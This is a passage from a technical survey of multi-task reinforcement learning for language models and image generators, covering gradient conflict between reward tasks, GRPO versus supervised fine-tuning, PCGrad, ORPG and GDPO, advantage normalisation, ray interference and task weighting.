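$$\Delta J_k \approx \langle g_k,\Delta\theta\rangle + \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H_k\,\Delta\theta$$
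where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the reward curves. At the peak, this term is zero or negative in every direction. If a model finishes a mathematics stage near its peak and then trains on code, the drop in its mathematics reward depends mainly on how far the code stage moves the parameters and how sensitive that reward is to movement in those directions. Elastic weight consolidation, described earlier, penalises movement in the directions to which the earlier task is sensitive.

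Once the code stage has moved the model away from the peak of the mathematics reward, the mathematics gradient points back towards that peak, so its inner product with further movement away from it is negative. A negative cosine between task gradients measured in the middle of a later stage may therefore result from earlier drift.

### What chance alone would produce

Two random directions in a space with many parameters are almost always close to perpendicular, because the positive and negative terms in their inner product mostly cancel. With $d$ parameters, the cosine of the angle between them typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.00003 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

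If two tasks are unrelated, the cosine between their gradients will be negative in about half of all measurements, but these cosines will be far too close to zero to matter. A conflict rate near 50% could also come from gradients that strongly agree in half of the batches and strongly oppose each other in the rest, which would matter a great deal. Only the sizes of the cosines distinguish the two cases.

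Noise makes the size of the cosine between two tasks' gradients hard to interpret, because each batch gives only an estimate of a task's gradient. If the noise in each estimate is ten times as long as the true gradient, even estimates from two batches of the same task will have a cosine of only about 0.01. The cosine between estimates from the same task is therefore a useful baseline for the cosine between tasks.

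Two studies report conflict rates close to one half. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the "gradient conflict ratio" while jointly training a language model with GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers. The ratio stayed between 0.499 and 0.513 over 100 steps. They conclude that the conflict is persistent, but unrelated gradients also give a ratio of one half, whether the ratio counts pairs of gradients with a negative cosine or parameters that the two gradients change in opposite directions.

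Yuan and colleagues also compared two publicly released versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from supervised fine-tuning and one from reinforcement learning. The two total updates had opposite signs for 44.91% of the parameters, which they call severe interference. Random signs would disagree for 50%, so the updates agreed slightly more often than chance. When they kept only the largest tenth of the entries in each update, the share fell to 7.1%. Chance would explain most of that drop. If the largest entries of each update were in random places, only a tenth of them would overlap, and half of those, or 5% of the entries kept from each update, would have opposite signs.

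The difference in length looks more serious, because the supervised update was about 30 times as long as the reinforcement learning update. If the gradients differed by the same factor, a cosine of −0.033 between them would be enough for the plain sum to reverse the progress of reinforcement learning.

The other rate comes from *CORD*, in which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as agents. They combined GRPO with self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that sees extra advice about the task. While Qwen3-1.7B trained on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the two gradients had a negative cosine in 48.2% of mini-batches, which is again close to the rate for unrelated gradients.

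Both studies compared two ways of learning the same task, so their findings may not apply to two different reward tasks, such as text rendering and layout, or mathematics and code.

### Two rewards that mostly agree

In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on helpfulness and safety, scoring the same replies for both. They computed a separate gradient for each reward at each of 100 optimisation steps. When they simply added the gradients, the average cosine between them was 0.69 in the first third of training, 0.62 in the second and 0.52 in the last, and they recorded no conflicts. These cosines are far above the chance level, so most of the time an update for helpfulness also improved safety.

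Conflicts appeared only with the paper's own method, ORPG, and with a version of it that lacked the projection step. In the last third of training, 19.1% of ORPG's updates involved conflicting gradients, and the average cosine between the gradients fell to 0.27. ORPG still ended with the highest scores on both rewards. One possible explanation is that the two rewards agree while the replies can still improve on both, and conflict once the easy gains are gone. The number of conflicts in a run is therefore a poor measure of how well joint training works.

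### Reinforcement learning on four reasoning tasks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on separate reward tasks in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small language model already trained to reason step by step, on mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles. They compared GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning on worked answers. They ran each method on a mixture of the four tasks and, separately, on one task after another in the order listed. These first runs trained a rank-64 adapter and left the original weights unchanged. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

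| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised, sequential | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| GRPO, joint | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| GRPO, sequential | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Sequential supervised training left the model worse than it started on all four tasks. Its accuracy on logic fell to 9.0% even though it was trained on logic last. Sequential GRPO improved the model on every task and did better than joint GRPO on all four, with an average gain of 8.1 percentage points compared with 4.3. Zhu and colleagues report these gains as 24.9% and 12.6%, but those figures are relative to the starting score on each task, and they are large because the starting scores on science, logic and code were low.

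Zhu and colleagues also measured how training on one task affected the other three. With GRPO, ten of the twelve effects were gains, one was zero and one was a loss of 0.4 points. Training on mathematics, for example, raised the science score by 7.6 points. With supervised fine-tuning, the untrained tasks lost 5.1 points on average, and training on science cut the logic score from 31.0% to 10.0%.

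They then repeated the experiment with all parameters trainable, with PPO instead of GRPO, and with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average gain over the starting model across six benchmarks, in percentage points. For the specialists, the gain on each benchmark is that of the model trained on that domain.

| Setting | Specialists | Joint | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO, adapter only | 5.8 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
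| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO, all trainable | 9.3 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, PPO, all trainable | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO, all trainable | 6.5 | 5.6 | 7.5 |

Sequential training beat the specialists in all four settings, as one would expect if each stage helps the other tasks a little. Joint training scored 0.4 to 2.4 points below the specialists. Zhu and colleagues suggest that gradients of unequal size may cause this shortfall, but they did not investigate it.

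### Why the updates barely overlap

Zhu and colleagues next compared the total parameter updates of the single-task runs. Between supervised runs on different tasks, the cosine similarities had absolute values between about 0.1 and 1, and some were negative. Between GRPO runs, they averaged around 0.00001, so the updates for mathematics and code were no more related than random directions would be in a model of this size. The GRPO updates were also much smaller, with an average length of 0.03 compared with 7.4 for supervised fine-tuning.

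Their explanation starts from the fact that GRPO's gradient leaves out whatever all the rollouts for a prompt have in common, such as ordinary grammar or a familiar layout. Let $S_k$ be the direction that makes rollout $k$ more likely, let $\bar S$ be the average of these directions over the $G$ rollouts for one prompt, and write $S_k = \bar S + \delta S_k$. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, the advantages $\hat A_k$ add up to zero, and the shared part cancels:
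$$\sum_{k=1}^{G} \hat A_k S_k = \bar S\sum_{k=1}^{G}\hat A_k + \sum_{k=1}^{G}\hat A_k\,\delta S_k = \sum_{k=1}^{G}\hat A_k\,\delta S_k$$
Supervised fine-tuning has no such cancellation, so each update also moves the model's general way of writing towards that of the worked answers.

The cancellation depends only on subtracting the group's mean, so it also holds for image generators trained with GRPO, whichever standard deviation the code divides by. It is exact only for the first update on a batch of rollouts. In later updates, GRPO multiplies each term by the ratio of new to old probabilities, so the weights no longer sum exactly to zero.

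Zhu and colleagues use this property to derive an upper limit on the inner product between two tasks' gradients. For supervised fine-tuning, the limit is the product of the typical lengths of the two tasks' directions $S$. For GRPO, it is the product of the typical lengths of the remainders $\delta S$. They measured lengths of about 7.1 for $S$ in supervised fine-tuning and about 0.01 for $\delta S$ in GRPO.

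Two gradients can conflict strongly even when their inner product is small. If both gradients in the two-parameter example were a hundred times shorter, their inner product would be ten thousand times smaller, but task 1 would still get worse whenever $g_2$ was three times as long as $g_1$. The cosine distinguishes unrelated gradients from opposed ones. Zhu and colleagues give a separate limit on the cosine, but they assume that the remainders of the two tasks barely overlap, which is close to what they set out to explain. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the limit is informative only if the overlap is below about one sixteenth, and they acknowledge that some pairs of tasks may not meet this condition.

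They also argue that independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. This applies to the noise in the gradients. The model learns from the average gradient that remains after the noise cancels, and two tasks' average gradients can point in related directions even when their samples are independent.

The analysis also doesn't explain why sequential supervised training did so badly. It predicts that supervised gradients for different tasks share a large common direction and so have a positive inner product, which means an update for one task should help the other. A simpler explanation is that the supervised updates were about 250 times as long as the GRPO updates. If the reward curved equally sharply along both updates, the second-order loss on an earlier task would be about 60,000 times larger for supervised training. The comparison isn't entirely fair to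 supervised fine-tuning, which used a learning rate about three times as high as GRPO's and different training data for mathematics and code.

### Adding the updates together

If the updates for different tasks had no effect on one another, adding them all to the starting model would give a model as good as each specialist at its own task. Zhu and colleagues tried this and report that the merged models kept 94.2% of the specialists' accuracy with 1.5 billion parameters and 95.1% with 7 billion. These figures include the accuracy that the starting model already had. The merged models recovered only about 71% and 51% of the specialists' gains over the starting model. Merging the supervised models the same way gave worse results than the starting model.

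They then removed one task's update at a time from the smaller merged model. The score on that task fell by 7.1 points on average, while the scores on the others rose by 0.6, so each update had slightly lowered the scores on the other tasks. A short joint GRPO run on 5% of the original amount of data closed the gap. The merged models then scored 10.7 and 8.0 points above their starting models, a larger gain than the specialists had made. So little extra training would probably not have been enough if the tasks had conflicted strongly.

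Zhu and colleagues trained a specialist on logic games such as Sudoku and mazes. Merging it with the mathematics specialist reduced performance by 4.0% on mathematics and 6.0% on the games, and merging it with the code specialist reduced performance by 3.3% on code and 4.9% on the games. For these pairs, the directions that made rollouts more likely overlapped in a two-dimensional plot, while those for mathematics, science, code and logic formed separate clusters. Interference in reinforcement learning therefore depends on which tasks are combined. The study covers only language models of up to 7 billion parameters, one order of stages, and tasks whose answers a program can check.

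### Tasks that help one another

A jointly trained model can also beat specialists on their own tasks. In *Audio-R1*, Jeong, Ravanelli and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts audio, on three kinds of multiple-choice question. The model had to recognise clips from the same recording, find the segment that belonged in a gap, or put shuffled segments in order. Each specialist trained for as many steps as the joint model, so it got about three times as much training on its own task. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

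| Training | Same recording | Missing segment | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.7 | 75.0 | 27.3 |
| Specialist for the task | 95.7 | 94.1 | 53.2 |
| Joint training | 97.6 | 96.4 | 59.7 |

The joint model outperformed the specialists on all three tasks despite training on less data for each, so interference, as defined here, was negative. Every specialist also improved on the two tasks it had not trained on. The tasks are closely related, since all three reward careful listening and use the same answer format. The specialists' extra steps repeated the same questions, which may have taught them less than new questions would have. The experiment shows that sharing parameters does not by itself cause interference.

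### Changing the gradients, or just the weights

PCGrad guarantees that a small update does not harm either of two tasks, but its practical effect may be modest. In the appendix to *ORPG*, Fang and colleagues write the projected update for two conflicting gradients as a weighted sum:
$$\Big(1-\frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_1\|^2}\Big)g_1 + \Big(1-\frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_2\|^2}\Big)g_2$$
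If the gradients have equal lengths, the weights are equal, and PCGrad only makes the plain sum longer. In the two-parameter example with equal lengths, the update is 1.5 times the plain sum. Raising the learning rate would have the same effect, and optimisers such as Adam largely cancel differences in overall length.

When the gradients differ in length, PCGrad gives the shorter one more weight. In the example where $g_2$ is three times as long, the weights are 2.5 for task 1 and 1.17 for task 2. A developer could get the same direction by weighting task 1 about 2.1 times as heavily as task 2. PCGrad's advantage is that it recalculates the weights at every step. If the cosine is −0.001, the projection changes each gradient by only 0.1% of its length.

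Vitaly Kurin and colleagues found in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) that simply adding the tasks' losses, with regularisation and stabilisation techniques standard in single-task training, matched or beat more complicated multi-task methods. They suggested that those methods may work partly as regularisation. Their experiments covered supervised learning on images and reinforcement learning for simulated robots, so the result may not hold for language models or image generators. Still, the experiments show that a fair test of a gradient method needs a well-tuned sum of the losses as its baseline.

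Objective-wise reconciled policy gradient (*ORPG*), a recent method, changes the update when gradients agree as well as when they conflict. A long gradient can dominate a sum even if it points in nearly the same direction as a short one. When the cosine is positive, ORPG therefore mixes the plain sum with a second combination in which the ratio of the two lengths is replaced by its square root, so that 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. The second combination makes up at most a quarter of the mix, and less when the cosine is small. At a cosine of 0.6, a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes about 7 to 1 in the mix. ORPG then rescales the result to the length of the plain sum. When the cosine is negative, it uses PCGrad's projection if the rewards matter equally. If one reward has priority, it projects only the other gradient.

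Fang and colleagues tested the two parts separately, with three training runs for each version. They scored helpfulness and safety with reward models. They also trained the model to solve mathematics problems correctly with shorter answers, giving correctness priority over length.

| Update rule | Helpfulness | Safety | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the two gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 | 66.04 |
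| Projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 | 66.15 |
| Length balancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 | 65.46 |
| ORPG, with both | 5.589 | 6.904 | 66.66 |

On helpfulness and safety, nearly all of the gain came from balancing the gradients' lengths. No gradients conflicted in the run with projection only, so its update rule was the same as the plain sum's, and the small difference between their scores is chance. In mathematics, the plain sum was within 0.6 points of ORPG and slightly better on a combined measure of accuracy and answer length (0.5236 compared with 0.5226).

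Ordinary GRPO, which adds the two rewards before computing advantages, reached only 60.69% in mathematics, so the version that simply sums the gradients already had most of ORPG's lead over it. All four versions use a separate objective for each reward and a length reward that compares only correct answers with one another. They also weight the two rewards equally. Since ORPG mainly strengthens the shorter gradient, a fixed, larger weight on the weaker reward might have achieved some of the same gain, but the ablation did not test this.

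CORD applies the one-sided projection to reinforcement learning and self-distillation. It keeps the reinforcement learning gradient intact and removes the opposing part of the distillation gradient. Yu and colleagues added it to three existing training methods for a model with 3 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the three methods' success rates rose from 76.4% to 77.9%, from 65.0% to 80.9%, and from 73.8% to 77.7%. On WebShop, two of the methods gained almost 4 points each and the third lost 0.3. The projection would have changed almost nothing if the gradients had been as close to perpendicular as random vectors are, so gains of this size suggest that some conflicts were strong. But each result comes from one training run, and the reported spread covers only repeated evaluations of the same model, so differences between training runs may account for some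 of the gains.

Projection needs a separate gradient for each objective. When two rewards score the same output, this takes extra computation because the training code must run one backward pass through the model per reward. With separate reward tasks, each output belongs to one task, so the total backward computation stays the same and the main overhead is the memory for one gradient per task. The code must also sum each task's gradient over the whole batch before projecting because, as Yu and colleagues point out, projecting smaller pieces of the batch one at a time usually gives a different update.

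## When one reward crowds out another

A task can be crowded out in joint training even when no gradients conflict. If two tasks' gradients are at right angles, a small step along their sum improves both, but most of the step comes from the longer gradient. In GRPO, the length of a task's gradient depends partly on how the code turns rewards into advantages, how often the model succeeds, and how long the outputs are. None of these depends on how much the developer cares about the task.

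### Adding rewards before normalising them

Suppose a model writes four replies to one prompt, and each reply gets two rewards of 0 or 1, one for format and one for correctness. Two replies are well formed but wrong, one is correct but badly formed, and one is both wrong and badly formed. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards to get 1, 1, 1 and 0, then subtracts the mean of 0.75 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.43, so the only correct reply gets the same advantage as the two well-formed wrong ones.

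*GDPO* normalises each reward separately, then takes their weighted sum as the advantage $A_i$ of reply $i$:
$$A_i = \sum_m w_m\,\frac{r_{m,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_m)}{\mathrm{std}(r_m)}$$
Here $r_{m,i}$ is reward $m$ for reply $i$, $w_m$ is that reward's weight, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the replies to one prompt. With equal weights, the replies in the example have these advantages:

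| Reply | Format, correctness | GRPO: add, then normalise | Format part | Correctness part | GDPO: normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | +0.58 | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.42 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | +0.58 | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | +0.58 | −1.00 | +1.73 | +0.73 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | −1.73 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

The correct reply now gets the strongest push, because a single success in four lies more standard deviations above the group's mean than either of two successes would. The rule amplifies whichever outcome is rare, including a rare failure. If three of the four replies had been well formed, the malformed one would have received −1.73 for format. GDPO therefore helps with a hard reward while successes are rare, but it also heavily penalises occasional failures on an easy one.

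After adding the parts, GDPO normalises the advantages across the whole batch so that using more rewards does not produce larger updates. Without this last step, some training runs failed to converge.

### What GDPO gained in tests

The first test trained Qwen2.5-Instruct, a small language model, to call software tools. One reward scored the format as 0 or 1, and the other scored the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter version's results on a separate benchmark, averaged over five training runs.

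| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

The third row shows how completely one reward can crowd out another. A likely reason is that the correctness reward has a wider range than the format reward. When all the replies in a group are equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation turns a one-point difference in format into an advantage comparable to those in other groups. Without the division, that difference is small next to correctness gaps of up to six points elsewhere in the batch.

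In the second test, language models received one reward for solving a mathematics problem correctly and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to learn. With the smallest model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness dropped. The table shows percentage accuracy on AIME, a hard competition benchmark.

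| Model | Start | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, but every trained model ended up less accurate than it started. With the smallest model, GDPO beat GRPO on all four easier benchmarks. Results for the other two models were mixed, with differences of less than a point either way.

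A change to the reward suggests that reasoning can be shortened without the fall on AIME. When the 7-billion-parameter model earned the length reward only for correct answers, GDPO raised its AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above the starting model, and cut the share of answers over the length limit from 85.6% to 12.3%. GRPO with the same reward reached 53.3% accuracy and left 29.2% of answers over the limit.

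Lowering the weight of the length reward worked less well. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Part of the reason, for ordinary GRPO, is that when all the answers in a group are wrong, only length makes their rewards differ, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight. GDPO does not have this cancellation, but a reward that nothing opposes will still rise to its maximum under a small weight, only more slowly.

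Fang and colleagues independently compared GDPO with GRPO in their experiments for *ORPG*. On helpfulness, GDPO scored 5.174 and GRPO 5.107. On safety, they scored 6.435 and 6.411, a gap smaller than the spread between training runs. In mathematics, GDPO's answers were about 11% shorter than GRPO's (1,392 tokens compared with 1,568), but its accuracy was 1.4 points lower. Normalising each reward separately strengthened the length reward here, as expected when that reward has the smaller spread. Separate normalisation changes the balance between rewards, but not necessarily in the direction the developer wants.

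### One divisor for every task

When each prompt has only one reward, summing cannot blur rewards together. The rewards can still crowd each other out if a batch mixes several tasks and the code divides all their advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch. According to Lee and colleagues, the public code for *Flow-GRPO* does this.

Suppose half the pictures in a batch have a pass-or-fail reward of 0 or 1, half of those pass, and the rest of the batch has a PickScore reward. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a version of PickScore rescaled to roughly 0 to 1, and reports a mean score of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.057 on its test prompts. With these numbers, the standard deviation of the whole batch is 0.39. A picture that passes is 0.5 above the pass-or-fail average, so its advantage is 0.5 / 0.39, or +1.3. A picture one standard deviation above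 the PickScore average gets 0.057 / 0.39, or about +0.15.

In a run on PickScore alone, the same picture would have received +1. Joint training has cut the preference signal to about a seventh of its size and left it at a ninth of the other task's, even though the gradients do not conflict. The real imbalance is probably larger, because some of PickScore's standard deviation of 0.057 is variation between prompts, which subtracting each group's mean removes. The imbalance persists even when 95% of pictures pass, because the pass-or-fail reward still has a standard deviation of 0.22, nearly four times that of PickScore.

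This effect occurs only when a batch mixes tasks. The joint run in *Flow-OPD* used a single task in each epoch, so a shared divisor is unlikely to explain the run's low scores.

Adam, the usual optimiser, does not correct the imbalance, because it divides each parameter's step by a running average of past gradient sizes that all the tasks share. If two tasks alternate and one has gradients nine times as long as the other's, the average settles at about 6.4 times the shorter length. Both tasks' steps are divided by that same average, so they still differ by a factor of nine.

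Multi-task systems use several other divisors. The simplest is the standard deviation of the prompt's own group, which gives every group the same spread whatever its reward. It also magnifies meaningless differences between near-identical pictures, which Wang and colleagues call "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. *FlowAWR* (2026), a method for image generators, limits this by setting a minimum divisor. With a minimum of 0.05, for example, a group with a standard deviation of 0.01 would get typical advantages of 0.2 instead of 1.

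Another choice is one divisor per task. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on nine kinds of long-document task, each with its own reward, such as exact match for retrieval and word overlap with a reference text for summaries. For task $k$ they divide by
$$\bar\sigma_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|U_k|}\sum_{u\in U_k}\sigma_u^2}$$
where $U_k$ is the set of prompts for that task and $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the rewards for prompt $u$. Suppose a task has two prompts with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.08. The shared divisor is 0.057, so typical advantages are about 0.18 for the first prompt and 1.4 for the second. Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation would have given 1 for both. The per-task rule puts advantages from different tasks on the same scale but keeps them small for prompts whose rewards are nearly tied.

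Ordinary GRPO raised the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 53.0 to 62.2. Adding this normalisation and extra weight for hard prompts, on the same data, raised it to 63.0. So either the scale differences between the nine quite different rewards did little harm, or GRPO's own division by each group's standard deviation had already removed most of the problem.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptRL*, handle GenEval, OCR and PickScore in a similar way. They assign one reward to each training prompt and normalise advantages within each reward category, which avoids tuning coefficients. They report strong results on all three rewards, but their system also trains a language model to rewrite the prompts, so it is unclear how much the normalisation contributed. *CrossTimeEdit* (2026) generates historical street views and scores each picture with three rewards. Simply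 adding the rewards could let one with high variance dominate the update, so the method adopts GDPO's separate normalisation and then clips extreme advantages.

Advantages of equal size do not guarantee gradients of equal size, because each output contributes its advantage multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability, and the typical size of that gradient can differ between tasks. The model also learns tasks at different speeds. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an earlier system, AgentRL, gives every task's advantages a mean of zero and a variance of one. It criticises this scheme for ignoring how much the model still explores on each task and how mature its behaviour on that task has become.

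### Tasks that give no signal

With a reward of 0 or 1, no divisor helps a group in which every output fails or every output succeeds, because all the advantages are then zero. If each output succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ outputs contains both a success and a failure is
$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 24 with a signal |
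|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 21% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 71% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% |

At a success rate of 1%, training with groups of eight samples needs about 13 prompts to find one that gives the model something to learn from. Rewards that give partial credit, such as OCR accuracy, rarely give all eight samples the same score. In a joint run, a strict and difficult task may therefore contribute almost nothing at first, while the easier tasks determine the direction of nearly every update.

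In the joint run of *Audio-R1*, Jeong and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and recorded the share of these groups with mixed results for each of the three audio tasks during training. The starting model was already good at recognising clips from the same recording. Accuracy on this task soon neared its ceiling, and mixed groups almost disappeared. Accuracy at finding the missing segment improved more gradually, and some mixed groups remained. Accuracy at putting segments in order started close to the 25% expected from guessing, and there were still many mixed groups late in training.

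The easy task kept using its share of the computation after the model had little left to learn from it. Jeong and colleagues suggest shifting later training towards tasks whose results are still mixed. Even with the fixed mixture, the joint model beat every specialist, so the wasted computation did not cancel the benefit of joint training.

A mixed group, with both correct and incorrect answers, doesn't guarantee a useful signal, though. A model that guesses among four options will produce a mixed group of eight answers about 90% of the time, and training then reinforces lucky guesses. The format reward can also dominate. Jeong and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.2, but in a group with no correct answers it is the only reward that varies, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the effect of the low weight.

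A comparison with supervised training on the same questions suggests that the model learned the ordering task slowly because it rarely succeeded. Supervised training reached 71.4% on that task, compared with 59.7% for joint reinforcement learning, but it did worse on matching recordings (94.1% compared with 97.6%) and missing segments (86.1% compared with 96.4%). Supervised training shows the model a correct answer every time, whereas reinforcement learning depends on the model finding one.

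Developers can monitor this easily. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), the documentation of a library for training image generators, defines a measure for the share of groups with zero spread. It treats a value that stays above about 0.5 as a sign that the task is saturated or badly matched to the model's ability. A falling average spread usually gives an earlier warning. In a joint run, developers need to compute the measure separately for each task. If three tasks have equal numbers of groups, and one has zero spread in 90% of its groups while the other two have zero spread in none, the overall value is only 0.3, which is below the 0.5 threshold.

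### Ray interference

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues at DeepMind gave an early account of this problem in *Ray Interference* (2019), before reinforcement learning on language models became common. They asked why reinforcement learning often improves in bursts separated by long plateaus, as if the model could learn only one thing at a time. They attributed this to a combination of two conditions: learning one task harms another, and the model learns a task more slowly the worse it is at that task. The second condition holds in reinforcement learning because a model that rarely succeeds generates few successes to learn from.

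They analysed the smallest case that shows the effect. A model faces one of two situations and picks one of two actions, earning a reward of 1 if the action matches the situation. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be its probabilities of choosing correctly in the first and second situations. One parameter, a general preference for one action over the other, affects both, so the cosine between the two gradients is always −0.5. In the limit of small steps, learning follows
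$$\dot J_1 = s_1\,(2s_1 - s_2), \qquad s_k = J_k(1-J_k)$$
where $\dot J_1$ is the rate at which $J_1$ changes. $s_k$ is largest when the model is right half the time, and close to zero when it nearly always fails or succeeds. The equation for $J_2$ is the same with the subscripts swapped.

If the model is right half the time in the first situation and a tenth of the time in the second, the first probability rises at a rate of 0.10 while the second falls at a rate of 0.006. Schaul and colleagues call this a "winner-take-all" region. The weaker task gets worse until the stronger one is nearly learned, and then has to improve from a lower starting point.

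Without the shared parameter, the conflict disappears and the rates become $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, or 0.063 and 0.008. Both tasks now improve, but the weaker one does so about eight times more slowly. If it had started at a 1% success rate, it would have improved more than 600 times more slowly. Rare successes are therefore enough to delay learning on a hard task, and the conflict makes performance on that task decline.

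GRPO should reduce the effect because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes updates larger when successes are rare. By the same calculation, this narrows the eightfold gap to about fivefold when groups are very large. With small groups, the benefit fades as the success rate approaches zero, because most groups then contain no successes.

Schaul and colleagues confirmed in simulation that both conditions matter. When they removed the shared parameter, or trained on the correct actions directly, the long plateaus disappeared. With eight tasks that all interfered with one another, the model typically learned the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted much longer than the one before. They also point out that several multi-task systems show no plateaus. Their models had only a handful of parameters, so the results show how the effect can arise but give little indication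 of how large it is in an image generator or a language model.

The analysis also gives a way to test for interference in real runs, by looking for a task that stalls while others improve and then picks up once those are learned. Training a separate network for each task avoids the interference, and Schaul and colleagues mention doing this and then distilling the networks into one as a general remedy.

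### Long outputs and short ones

An image generator usually takes the same number of denoising steps for every picture, but a mathematical solution may be ten times as long as a chat reply. There are two common ways for the training code to average over tokens. Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the objective for token $t$ of reply $i$, $T_i$ the reply's length, and $N$ the number of replies:
$$L_{\text{reply}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i T_i}$$
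The first weights every reply equally, and the second weights every token equally.

In a batch with equal numbers of 4,000-token mathematics solutions and 400-token chat replies, averaging over all tokens gives mathematics 91% of the total weight. Averaging within each reply first, then across replies, gives each task half the weight, but a token in a solution then counts a tenth as much as a token in a chat reply.

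Neither rule necessarily gives the two tasks gradients of equal length. If the gradients for different tokens pointed in unrelated directions, the sum over ten times as many tokens would be only about 3.2 times as long. The mathematics gradient would then be about 3.2 times as long as the chat gradient under the token average, and about a third as long under the reply average.

The choice of average varies even within single studies. *GDPO* states its objective with the reply average but uses the token average in its mathematics runs. Fang and colleagues use the token average for helpfulness and safety and the reply average for mathematics. A joint run that mixes long and short tasks could average over each task's tokens separately, then combine these averages with chosen weights. This needs no extra computation, although the average for a task with only a few short replies in the batch will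 be noisy.

### Weights, sampling and schedules

Once the scales are aligned, a developer can still favour a task by weighting it more heavily or giving it more prompts. Doubling a task's weight doubles both its signal and its noise. Doubling its prompts also doubles its total signal but raises the noise by only about 40%, though it requires generating and scoring twice as many outputs. Weighting has no effect on a group in which every output fails, because the group provides no signal to increase. More prompts, or easier ones, raise the chance that the model finds a success.

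Rare tasks can be almost absent from training. In the *GoLongRL* data, four of the nine tasks supply 92% of the examples, and summaries make up only 120 of the 22,965. A random batch of 128 prompts would contain at least one summary about half the time.

Some methods set the weights automatically from how well the model is doing. *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026), on models that turn images and instructions into actions, keeps a running estimate of success on each task and gives larger weights, up to a limit, to successes on tasks with lower estimates. It also scales positive and negative advantages separately, because subtracting one mean from the whole batch can flip their signs. If the batch mean is +0.3, an output with an advantage of +0.1 ends up at −0.2, so training discourages it even though it did better than expected.

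Weighting by difficulty requires a sound measure of difficulty. Lv and colleagues argue that raw rewards are an unreliable measure when tasks use different metrics. A good summary may share only a third of its words with the reference, so a rule that treats a score of 0.33 as a low success rate would keep giving summarisation extra weight after the model had mastered it. Weighting by difficulty can also waste computation on prompts that are impossible or have a wrong answer key.

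The opposite policy gives more training to whichever task has recently improved fastest. It carries the risk that Schaul and colleagues warn about, because a task that is already learning gets more data and learns even faster, which strengthens the winner-take-all effect.

Update order also matters. If the code takes a separate optimiser step for each task in turn, the scores favour the last task trained before a checkpoint. Summing the gradients of all the tasks before each step removes this alternation and needs no more memory than ordinary gradient accumulation, but with three tasks the model takes only a third as many steps for the same number of outputs. The advantages must still be normalised separately for each task, because otherwise a task with a larger gradient can dominate the sum.

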